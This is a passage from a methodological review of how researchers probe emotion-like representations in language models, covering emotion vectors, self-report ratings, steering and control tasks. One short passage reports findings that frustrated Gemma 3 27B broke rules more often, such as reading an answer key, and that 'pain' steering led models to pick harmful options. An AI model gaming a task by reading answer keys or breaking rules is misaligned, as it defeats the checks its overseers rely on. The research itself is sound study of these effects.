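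The ability to predict an emotion word from its usual signs is enough to explain this result, since a paragraph about clenched fists and broken mugs makes "angry" a likely next word. The lists also contain the kind of cue that the prompt encourages, such as "tears" and "crying" for sadness and "trem", the start of "tremble", for fear. So the vectors link an emotion's name with its usual signs, but we can't tell from these lists alone whether the model has worked out what a character feels.

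In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories and then processed them to produce the emotion vectors, so the vectors may partly reflect how the model recognises its own habits of describing emotion. Hollowell's replication avoids this by running Claude's stories through Gemma, but it still covers only emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction.

### Agreement with human ratings

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two main axes, the first two principal components of the 171 vectors, with human ratings of valence and arousal. These ratings come from a 1977 study by the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian and cover 45 of the 171 words. The ratings were not used to find the components.

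Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The table also includes a simpler comparison, in which Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to rate the emotion words directly on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Correlation with human ratings of 45 words | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
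| Emotion vectors, base Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Claude's own ratings of the words | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With only 45 words, the estimates are imprecise. Hollowell's 95% confidence intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so the two models may not differ. But the correlations are clearly not due to chance. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real ones.

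Gemma had no assistant training, so the valence axis does not depend on a model learning to play a helpful character. But knowledge of word meanings could still account for both axes, since asking Claude directly recovers the human ratings better than the vectors do. Hollowell also found much of the valence axis in Gemma's word vectors before the first layer. The first two components together make up only about 40% of the variance among Gemma's emotion vectors, so most of the variation among those vectors lies outside these two axes.

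Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, even though the arousal correlation almost equals the original, because that correlation depends on the word list and the layer. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between arousal and the second component fell to 0.43, and in two out of three subsets another component matched arousal better. This explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues (2026), who used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal. The correlation also changes sign across Gemma's 46 layers, from −0.28 at layer 10 to +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and is reliably positive only from layer 27 onwards.

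The model may still contain information about arousal. When Hollowell used the human ratings to find the best combination of several components, the correlation reached 0.89. But whether arousal is a main axis of the vectors depends on the layer and the word list, so a researcher who uses the second component as an arousal probe may be measuring something else.

Hollowell also tested whether the arrangement of the vectors is only a product of Claude's stories. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell measured how closely the two scores rise and fall together over 831,703 tokens of other text. These values correlated at 0.91 with the cosine similarities between the vectors. But vectors that point in nearly the same direction give nearly the same score to any text. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, the two sets of values would be identical, whatever the vectors represented. Real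 hidden states don't vary so evenly, so the match was not guaranteed, but it is weak evidence about whether the vectors would be the same with another author's stories.

### Changing the author

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* addresses that question with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both sets of stories, which separates the effect of the reader from the effect of the writer. The researchers used 40 neutral stories instead of dialogues for the projection and took human ratings from Mohammad's NRC lexicon. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

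| Model that reads the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears regardless of who wrote the stories, but the arousal correlation at least roughly doubles for both reader models when the stories come from Gemma. Apertus gets a much higher arousal correlation from Gemma's stories than from its own, so the difference is not simply due to each model doing best on its own prose.

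The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not analyse the texts. If they are right, a weak arousal axis can be caused by the model that wrote the stories. If that model makes "furious" and "annoyed" characters behave alike, the two groups of stories will produce nearly the same average hidden state in any model that reads them, however capable, and the resulting vectors can't separate the two emotions. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study.

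Sofroniew and colleagues had made a narrower check of this kind by computing a second set of vectors from dialogues instead of stories. On texts that imply an emotion without naming it, the scores from the two sets agreed fairly well, with an average r² of 0.66 across emotions. But Claude wrote both the stories and the dialogues, so the check varies the format but not the author.

The advice to read hidden states two thirds of the way through the model doesn't transfer reliably either. When Gemma-4-E4B processed the Apertus stories, the correlation between its first component and valence fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A replication at only the usual depth would have found almost no valence axis in this model. The overall arrangement of the vectors stayed similar from layer to layer, so the model may well have kept information about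 valence, but not as its main axis.

### Reading stories or writing them

In all the studies above, the model under study reads finished texts. A researcher can also record its hidden states while it writes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the two approaches for 20 emotions. In the generation-based version, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state halfway through each. In the reading-based version, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state at the last token. Both versions used the middle layer.

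Jeong judged the vectors by their average cosine similarity to one another and treated a lower value as better separation of the emotions. Generation gave the lower value in all seven comparisons. The difference was large in SmolLM2 1.7B (0.36 against 0.67) and small in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B (0.63 against 0.67). Jeong concluded that generation is the better method.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the two versions also differ in the number of texts, the token position and the author. Generation has the same weakness as role-play, because the prompt that names the emotion is still in the model's context.

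Low similarity between vectors is also a poor measure of their quality. Twenty random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have an average cosine similarity of about 0, so random vectors would score better than both methods on this measure. Vectors can be well separated because they represent the emotions distinctly or because they are noisy.

The statistics add less support than they seem to. Jeong tested the difference in SmolLM2 by leaving out one story or passage at a time and recalculating. This produced ten values for generation and three for reading, with a p-value of 0.007 and an effect size of −107.5. But any two of the ten values share most of their stories, so the values vary little, and dividing by that small spread inflates the effect size. The p-value is 2/286, the smallest two-sided result this test can give when comparing ten values with three, and the test gives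 it whenever the two groups do not overlap.

Jeong also reported that no model placed opposite emotions in opposite directions. Even for happiness and sadness, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.32. Jeong took this as a sign that the method of Sofroniew and colleagues does not transfer fully to small models. But Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions, and this difference alone can change the sign. For example, if happy stories average (3, 1) and sad ones (3, −1) relative to neutral text, where the first number is whatever emotional stories share, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting their common average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The positive values in small models may therefore reflect a shared emotional or narrative component rather than a missing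 valence axis.

A follow-up by the same researcher changes how the original comparison reads. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, asked whether different methods arrange the emotions in the same way. The procedure is to list the distances between all pairs of emotions under one method, do the same under another, and compute the rank correlation ρ between the lists. Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For two models, Jeong separated several differences that the first study had mixed together:

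| What differs between the two sets of vectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or generation | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Details of the generation method | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Precision of the model's numbers (16-bit or 8-bit) | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The first study had run its two largest models in 8-bit form to save memory and the smaller ones in 16-bit form. The follow-up shows that this choice affects the results differently in different models. Jeong adds that a ρ computed between two earlier experiments mixes all these influences. It overstated the agreement for Mistral and understated it for Llama. The apparent effect of the extraction method was therefore a combination of several effects, although the disagreement between reading and generation in Mistral remained when precision was held constant.

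The result in the second row weakens the original conclusion most. Jeong varied eight details, including the number of prompts, the length of the stories, the token position and the layer. When these details varied, two sets of generation-based vectors from the same model agreed no better than unrelated ones. So the low similarity among generation-based vectors in Jeong's first study may have been partly noise.

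The effect of precision probably has a similar cause. When a model generates text, a small numerical difference can change one word, and every later word may then differ. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions may have produced different vectors partly because they wrote different stories. There were also few stories to average over. Jeong's procedure always selects the most probable next token, so repeated runs of one prompt should return the same text. The follow-up used five prompts to generate 50 samples per emotion, which would then contain only about five distinct stories.

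For the main part of the follow-up, Jeong went back to having models read text, and gave 12 small models the same passages for 21 emotions. Among the assistant-trained versions of five model families, ρ now ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong interprets this as a shared geometry of emotion that does not depend on the model's design, but the agreement could also come partly from the passages. If the passages for guilt and sadness both mention a funeral, all 12 models will place the two emotions closer together. Giving the same models a second, independently written set of passages would separate the two explanations, since a real shared geometry should also appear with the new text.

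## Can role-play or self-report label a model's own state?

The label on a story describes a fictional character. To label a model's own state, researchers have instructed models to be happy or angry, asked them how they feel, and rewarded or punished them during training.

### The instruction as a label

For their role-play probes, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to help write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They banned explicit emotion words from all 480 event descriptions. Llama 3.2 3B then responded to every event six times, each time with a system prompt telling it to express a different emotion. It complied in about 99% of cases, and Wang and colleagues kept only these. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything.

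To remove the content of the event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions:

> d(s, e) = h(s, e) − mean of h(s, e′) over the six emotions e′

Here h(s, e) is the hidden state for event s under the instruction to express emotion e. The event's contribution largely cancels, as with the shared topics of the stories. This leaves whatever the instruction changed, including any trace of its own wording.

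This trace alone can explain the probe's perfect score at the first layer. If only the emotion word differs between two prompts, the vectors that the first attention step adds to the last token differ by approximately

> a × M × (x(angry) − x(sad))

where x is a word's vector before the first layer, M is a fixed matrix and a is the attention weight on the emotion word. Neither M nor x depends on the event, so the difference points in nearly the same direction for all 480 events. It may be tiny, but after the subtraction there is little else for the probe to confuse it with. In plots of the hidden states before the subtraction, the six emotions still overlapped at the first layer, and clusters appeared only from layer 9 onwards. Instructions to mention one of six cities would probably give a perfect score at the first layer too.

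The directions from deeper layers do affect what the model writes. Wang and colleagues deleted the instruction and added an emotion direction v(e) to the last input token at layers 11 to 20:

> new h = h + 8 × RMS(h) × v(e)

RMS(h) is the typical size of an entry in h, so the size of the push is proportional to that of the hidden state. For events not used to compute the directions, 91% of the responses expressed the intended emotion. Directions that only recorded the presence of a word, without affecting the output, could not produce this result. But a direction that represents the instruction "sound angry" would pass this test as easily as one that represents anger, because adding it amounts to giving the model that instruction.

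Wang and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, and measured how far the emotion score fell. Switching off a few heads per layer caused most of the drop, and the team interprets these heads as part of an emotion circuit. But the instruction was still in the prompt during this test, so some of the heads may simply copy it to later tokens.

### Removing the instruction

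Martorell and Bianchi built probes for four contrasts, which they call wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). For each contrast, a model answers 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as "What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?", under each of two opposed system prompts. Each probe is the difference between the means of the two sets of responses, with each coordinate divided by its variance so that a few extreme coordinates don't dominate.

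They then tested whether the probes work without an instruction in the context. At 100 points in ordinary conversations, they added a sentence such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible" to the user's message and had the model write a new response. They deleted the added sentence before applying the probe to the response, so a leftover instruction couldn't explain any difference in scores. The scores differed in the expected direction for all four contrasts in all eight models, and 31 of these 32 differences were statistically significant. The median gap was 3.1 standard deviations for wellbeing and 6.7 for focus.

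The style of the response can still reveal the emotion label after the instruction is deleted, because the model wrote the response under that instruction. Under the system prompt for sadness, the model must avoid exclamation marks, and "the sadness should show mostly in phrasing and cadence". The boredom prompt requires minimal responses with little detail, and the distraction prompt requires tangents and unfinished thoughts. The happiness and sadness prompts also include a statement that the model is not acting, but the label still records only which prompt the model received. The model could write the same gloomy explanation of photosynthesis whether or not any state of the model corresponds to the gloom.

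Martorell and Bianchi also read the probes at the token that opens a response, before the model has written any of it. In 30 of the 32 cases, this reading correlated positively with the average over the response that followed, with median correlations between 0.32 and 0.45 for the four contrasts. The probes therefore seem to detect, at least in part, the tone the model is about to adopt, and not only words already written. That is closer to an internal state than finished text is, but it may be no more than a choice of tone to suit the conversation.

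### One wording among many

Role-play labels also depend on how the researcher phrases the role. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for a different property, a model's sense that it is being tested. Noël wrapped the same task text in six phrasings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use. Pairing each of the first six with each of the second six gave 36 probe directions per model, all nominally for the same concept.

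Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37. About a quarter (27%) of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. Changing only the wording for ordinary use reversed the correlation between probe score and model size across four Qwen models, from +0.94 to −0.82.

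Prompt wording may affect Martorell and Bianchi's probes less than Noël's, because their averages cover only the responses, while Noël's include the tokens of the wording itself. But they used one pair of prompts per contrast, which they had tuned on a single model, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording matters. More training questions would not help much, since in Noël's data a single task was enough to recover the direction for a given wording almost exactly. Using several independently written prompts for "sad" and "happy" would help more.

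### Rating a word

With self-report, the label comes from the model's own answer instead of the researcher's instruction. The question determines what the answer describes. "How pleasant is anger?" is about the meaning of a word. "How happy are you right now?" is nominally about the model's current state, and "How happy did you feel while writing your last response?" is about an earlier one.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, asked models to rate words. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged its answers over three versions of the question. Separately, they computed an emotion vector for each label from GoEmotions comments, by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral comments. They then looked for a combination of the vectors' principal components that predicts the ratings,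 by choosing weights w that minimise

> Σ (z(e) · w − rating(e))² + λ‖w‖²

Here z(e) lists the position of emotion e on each component, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. The resulting axes correlated with the ratings at r = 0.97 for valence and r = 0.87 for arousal.

With only 27 labels, some of this agreement could come from fitting noise. An unpenalized regression on k components would explain k/26 of the variance in random ratings on average, so ten components would give a correlation of about 0.62. A harder test used 44,728 English words with human ratings from the NRC lexicon. The best correlations at any layer were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the low arousal correlation to the lack of context, since an isolated word doesn't describe a situation.

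A model's word ratings mostly reflect its knowledge of English. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's ratings of the 27 labels with human ones, the fit for valence stayed the same and the fit for arousal improved in all three models they tested, from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama. If the model's ratings contained private information about its own states, we would expect them to match its hidden states better than human ratings do. Sun and colleagues also point out a mismatch between their ratings, which come from single words, and their vectors, which come from whole comments.

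Word meanings may explain some of the axes' effects on behaviour. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards low arousal, its refusal rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 86%, while steering in random directions had no systematic effect. They propose that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", have positions on the valence and arousal axes, so moving the hidden states along an axis directly changes how likely the model is to produce those words. If so, a model can start refusing requests without entering anything like a calm or gloomy state.

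### Asking a model how it feels

Martorell and Bianchi asked models about current states and past responses. They used three LLaMA models, four Gemma models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a human user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as sourdough baking, and they chose the other 40 to elicit one of the states, such as boredom or impulsiveness.

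After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, for example how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones. Models tend to choose the same digit again and again. To recover finer differences, the researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each:

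> rating = Σ i × p(i), for i = 0, …, 9

A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 gets a rating of 5.3, even though it would usually answer "5".

Each rating was compared with the matching probe at two main points: averaged over the response before the question, and at the token where the answer begins. Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations of model and contrast showed a significant positive association, and in these the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. At the start of the answer, 19 combinations showed a significant positive association, and the average was 13.6%.

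Those two averages cover different combinations, and including only the significant ones inflates both. Over all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the variation before the question and 8.4% after it. The table gives the change in rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the probe, averaged over the eight models.

| Contrast | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift in the probe after the question (SD) |
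|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 |

These associations exclude the general trend over the ten turns, and including it makes the agreement worse. Between the first turn and the last, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose by 0.7 points on average, while the wellbeing probe's reading fell by 0.6 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same pattern.

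The association before the question might be weak because the model rates how it feels now, while the probe covers the response it has just finished. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that response. This raised the association by at most 0.05, and it never exceeded 0.11.

### What the question does to the probe

The last column of the table shows how far the probe's reading shifts when the model receives a rating question, compared with the start of its next response in the original conversation. The median absolute shift across the 32 combinations was 3.1 standard deviations. A researcher who reads the probe while the model is rating itself is therefore measuring a very different state from the one during the conversation.

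The emotional content of the question hardly matters. A question about the length of the last response moved the wellbeing probe by 2.9 standard deviations, about as much as a question about how happy the model was. Every question requires a single-digit answer, and this format may well cause the shift. The interest probe moved furthest, towards boredom in all eight models. Its training prompt had defined boredom partly by minimal responses, and a single digit is a minimal response. If this explanation is right, the shift is further evidence that role-play labels train a probe to detect the style of a response.

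The format alone can't explain the rise in association after the question, because it doesn't determine which digit the model chooses. Happiness ratings had an association of 0.33 with the wellbeing probe after the happiness question, but only 0.07 after the question about length at the same turn. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the rating depends on the state that its own question produces. But the model also computes the digit from the hidden state at exactly this token, so that state must contain information about the answer. A direction for happiness could therefore pick up whether the model is about to answer 4 or 7, whether or not the number describes anything.

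The ratings are not very specific either. With four probes, a rating would be expected to follow its own probe most closely in 8 of the 32 cases by chance, and it did so in 9. In LLaMA 3B, the rating of focus had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe but only 0.03 with the focus probe. However, a more sensitive comparison, based on how far a rating's own probe trailed the strongest of the others, found a slight preference for the rating's own probe.

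Some of the ratings may reflect an overall impression of the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi also had the models rate how happy "the assistant" and "the user" seemed. A model's rating of its own happiness was associated with its rating of the assistant's happiness at 0.39 and the user's at 0.27. For focus, the association with the user's rating was stronger than the association with the assistant's.

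### Steering the rating

A correlation does not show whether the rating depends on the state the probe measures. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi added the probe's direction to the hidden states throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Going from negative to positive steering raised happiness ratings by 2.1 points on average and the other three ratings by about one point.

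Adding any large vector might change the rating, so the researchers repeated the test in two models with 20 random directions of the same length. In LLaMA 3B, the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity each moved the rating more than every random direction did, but seven random directions moved the happiness rating more than the wellbeing probe did. In LLaMA 1B, only the wellbeing probe had a larger effect than all 20 random directions. For each of the other three contrasts, at least 11 random directions had a larger effect than the probe. Without this control, the 1.3-point shift in LLaMA 1B's impulsivity rating would have looked like good evidence for the probe.

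Martorell and Bianchi also steered LLaMA 3B at only some of the tokens. The table shows the change in rating, in points, from negative to positive steering.

| Contrast | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

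Steering the model before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four contrasts, although it moved the probe score of the last response by 9 to 16 times its usual variation. If the rating drew on a memory of the model's earlier state, such a large change should have affected it. The rating evidently depends on the hidden states during the question and the answer, so it's a poor label for the model's earlier state.

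### An earlier version with the opposite conclusion

The first version of this study, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, concluded that small models can track their own emotive states numerically. It focused on LLaMA 3B and used 40 conversations. The model's ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe readings from before the question, and steering moved all four ratings in the expected direction. The paper took the steering result as proof that the reports depend causally on the internal state. The revised version, *Don't Ask*, concludes that the ratings are weak evidence of the state before the question.

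The steering results of the two versions are compatible. The first version steered the model while it was answering, and the later test, which steered at separate positions, showed that most of the effect comes from steering during the answer.

The correlations are harder to reconcile. In the first version, the ratings and probe readings already correlated at 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn, so a shared drift over the ten turns is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparable figure in the revision, averaged over eight models, is 0.13. For LLaMA 3B, the revision found associations of only 0.01 to 0.06 within conversations before the question, none of them significant. The revision used new conversations and a different formula for the probes, and either change may have contributed to the difference. The later result deserves more weight because it covers more models and conversations,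 but such a large reversal suggests that these measurements are sensitive to details of the method.

The first version reported that a probe explained up to 93% of the variation in one of LLaMA 8B's ratings, but in the revision, the average association between the probe's reading before the question and the model's rating did not grow significantly with model size in either the LLaMA or the Gemma family. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) finds that several independent measures of a model's wellbeing agree more closely in larger models. Both findings could be correct, because a larger model may portray its character more consistently across tests without becoming better at reporting an earlier hidden state.

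### Circular labels

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the model's ratings of its own happiness and then cites the probe's accuracy as evidence that the ratings are true. This check is circular. At the token just before the answer, the probability of each digit depends only on the last layer's hidden state h:

> p(i) ∝ exp(u(i) · h)

where u(i) is the model's fixed output vector for digit i. The rating is therefore a function of h, and a sufficiently flexible probe can recover it there whether or not it is honest. Imagine a model that answers 8 whenever the user has said thank you and 5 otherwise. The probe learns to detect thanks, and the "internal state" then agrees perfectly with the self-report.

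Martorell and Bianchi avoid this circularity because their probe labels come from role-play. Agreement between their probes and the ratings would therefore have been informative, although both could still reflect what a model has learned about the word "happy". When the two disagree, comparing them can't show whether the ratings are inaccurate or describe something that a probe for acted tone doesn't measure.

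One check on self-reports is to test whether a classifier given only the conversation, not the hidden states, predicts the ratings as well as the probe does. If it does, the ratings needn't involve any privileged access to the model's internal state. Martorell and Bianchi cite Singh and colleagues (2026), who matched several published introspection results with classifiers of this kind.

Researchers can also create the state themselves, so that they know the right answer in advance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed anything. Some models could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept. This shows that a self-report can depend on an internal state under some conditions. It doesn't validate a model's ratings of its own happiness in ordinary conversation,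 where the correct answer is unknown because nobody has inserted a state.

### Labels from reward

Reward can serve as a label that involves neither emotion words nor self-description. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen for their lack of emotional associations. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a rolodex brought a penalty, and receipts were neutral. They then computed one vector from the moves that led to the reward and another from the moves that led to the penalty, so the label depended only on where a move led.

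The vectors were nevertheless related to emotion. The punishment vector makes words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligns with negative emotion concepts. When Han and colleagues steered models with it on unrelated tasks, the models gave negative self-reports, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and repeatedly abandoned their own lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Swapping the emoji gave similar results, so the effects don't come from a hidden association with rulers or rolodexes.

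The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, partly because of how they are calculated. Each vector is the average for one outcome minus the average for the other two, so if the three averages were equally far apart, the vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the neutral moves as the baseline, which would give +0.5 under the same assumption, and found that the vectors were still opposed.

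Steering had similar effects on models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues infer that training used a direction that already existed in the model. They call this direction a functional welfare axis, meaning that it represents how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

This method is attractive for emotion probing because its labels don't build in a connection with emotion. When the vector changes a self-report, the evidence isn't circular, because self-reports weren't used to find the vector. But the label distinguishes only good outcomes from bad ones, so it can't teach a probe to separate fear from sadness. The vector also responds to whether the model has answered maths and general knowledge questions correctly, even at equal levels of confidence. It may therefore represent success and failure,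 or right and wrong answers, more than a mood-like state.

Most of the effects persisted when Han and colleagues replaced the reward with training on examples of good moves, which suggests that learning which move is correct is enough to produce them. The punishment vector also promotes words for failure, so it could produce negative self-reports in the same direct way that Sun and colleagues propose for refusals.

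Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* and find that states arising without steering are weaker and less consistent than those researchers induce by editing hidden states. In one study they cite, steering along a "pain" direction often led models to choose a harmful option, but conversations that raised the reading on the same direction never did. They also cite Martorell and Bianchi's work as evidence that self-reports track probes, which was the conclusion of that work's first version.

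Jhaveri and colleagues propose a test that controls for the text. They repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without any steering. This raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. For example, the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own narrated solutions and gave both versions the same conversation history. The fine-tuned copy showed less frustration and broke fewer rules. The wording of the conversation can't explain this difference, but the fine-tuning may simply have taught the copy a calmer way of working.

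## What do control tasks and selectivity scores establish?

A probe may match its labels because the hidden states separate the emotions, or because it has memorised which label goes with which word. Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise. Researchers often treat a good control-task result as evidence that the hidden states represent the property being probed, which is a much stronger claim.

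### The original control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Each probe took as input the hidden state of one word in ELMo, a language model from 2018, and predicted the word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags.

In the control task, every distinct word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "Bill" might be tagged as an adverb and "furious" as a plural noun. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so to do well, a probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and output the tag that word had in training.

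A probe can recall tags this way only because words repeat. If "bill" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can reuse the tag it memorised, but it can only guess the tag of a word that did not occur in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

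| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network can memorise far more than the linear probe. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

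To see how to read a selectivity score, suppose two probes each assign one of four emotions to every word in a set of messages, so that chance accuracy is 25%.

| Probe | Real labels | Random label per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 38% | 48 |
| B | 88% | 84% | 4 |

Probe B could have reached nearly all of its 88% accuracy with a lookup table from words to labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states group words by emotion. Probe A got only 38% when the labels were arbitrary, so most of its 86% must come from some regular relation between the hidden states and the real labels. B's low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorised anything, because it may use the same relation as A.

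### One random label per text

Emotion labels usually apply to whole texts, and Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to use control tasks there. The obvious adaptation is to shuffle the labels among the texts and train the probe again. But if every test text is new, a probe that memorised its training texts has nothing to carry over. With K equally common emotions, and predictions that are unrelated to the test labels, the expected accuracy is

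> Σ p(prediction = k) × 1/K = 1/K, summed over the K emotions

This holds for any probe. One that has memorised every training label does no better than one that has learned nothing.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, 53 points below the best probe trained on the real ones. This difference is just accuracy minus chance, though it looks like excellent selectivity. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a selectivity of 0.469 for a probe that detects the nationality of the persona a model adopts. That figure is the probe's accuracy of 0.968 minus a shuffled-label score of 0.499, which is about chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and takes high selectivity as a sign that the result isn't an artefact of the type of probe. This inference holds only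 if the same questions occur in both the training and the test data.

Shuffling whole texts can still reveal a fault, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets, if the shuffled score is well above chance. Repeated shuffles also show how high a score could arise by luck, which is how Hollowell and Choi and Weber used them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its shuffle only as a check on the association between labels and hidden states, and adds a separate test based on the wording.

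Researchers who shuffle the labels of their texts to measure a probe's capacity should look at training accuracy, because held-out accuracy on shuffled labels doesn't show how much the probe can memorise. A linear probe on hidden states of d numbers can normally fit any two-way labelling of up to d + 1 texts. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, it could fit 4,000 random labels perfectly, so even a simple probe can memorise a small emotion dataset.

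### Random labels for keywords and topics

A useful control task for emotion needs a unit that occurs in both the training and the test texts, such as a keyword, a topic or a sentence template. In Hewitt and Liang's task, that unit is the word. With the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues, a researcher could give each of the 100 topics a random emotion, train the probe on some stories from every topic and test it on the others. High accuracy would show that the probe can learn which label goes with each topic. This wouldn't matter much for these stories, because every emotion shares the same topics, but it would be a serious concern in a corpus where most of the angry texts are about billing. The researcher could then put all texts on a given topic in either the training set or the test set, so that memorised topics don't help in the test.

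Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide a good example of such controls. They had language models solve problems step by step, then copied the hidden state of each generated token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if it led to the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and used probes to predict this label. Hidden states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning.

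To check this, they built two controls around position:

- The origin control gives all hidden states at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but it becomes random which questions succeed there. A probe can beat chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

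The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks, where chance is 0.5.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can detect position to some extent. The within-position control is more informative about the real result because it measures how well the probes would do using position alone, which is barely above chance. Neither control holds the question fixed, so a probe that recognised easy questions would pass both.

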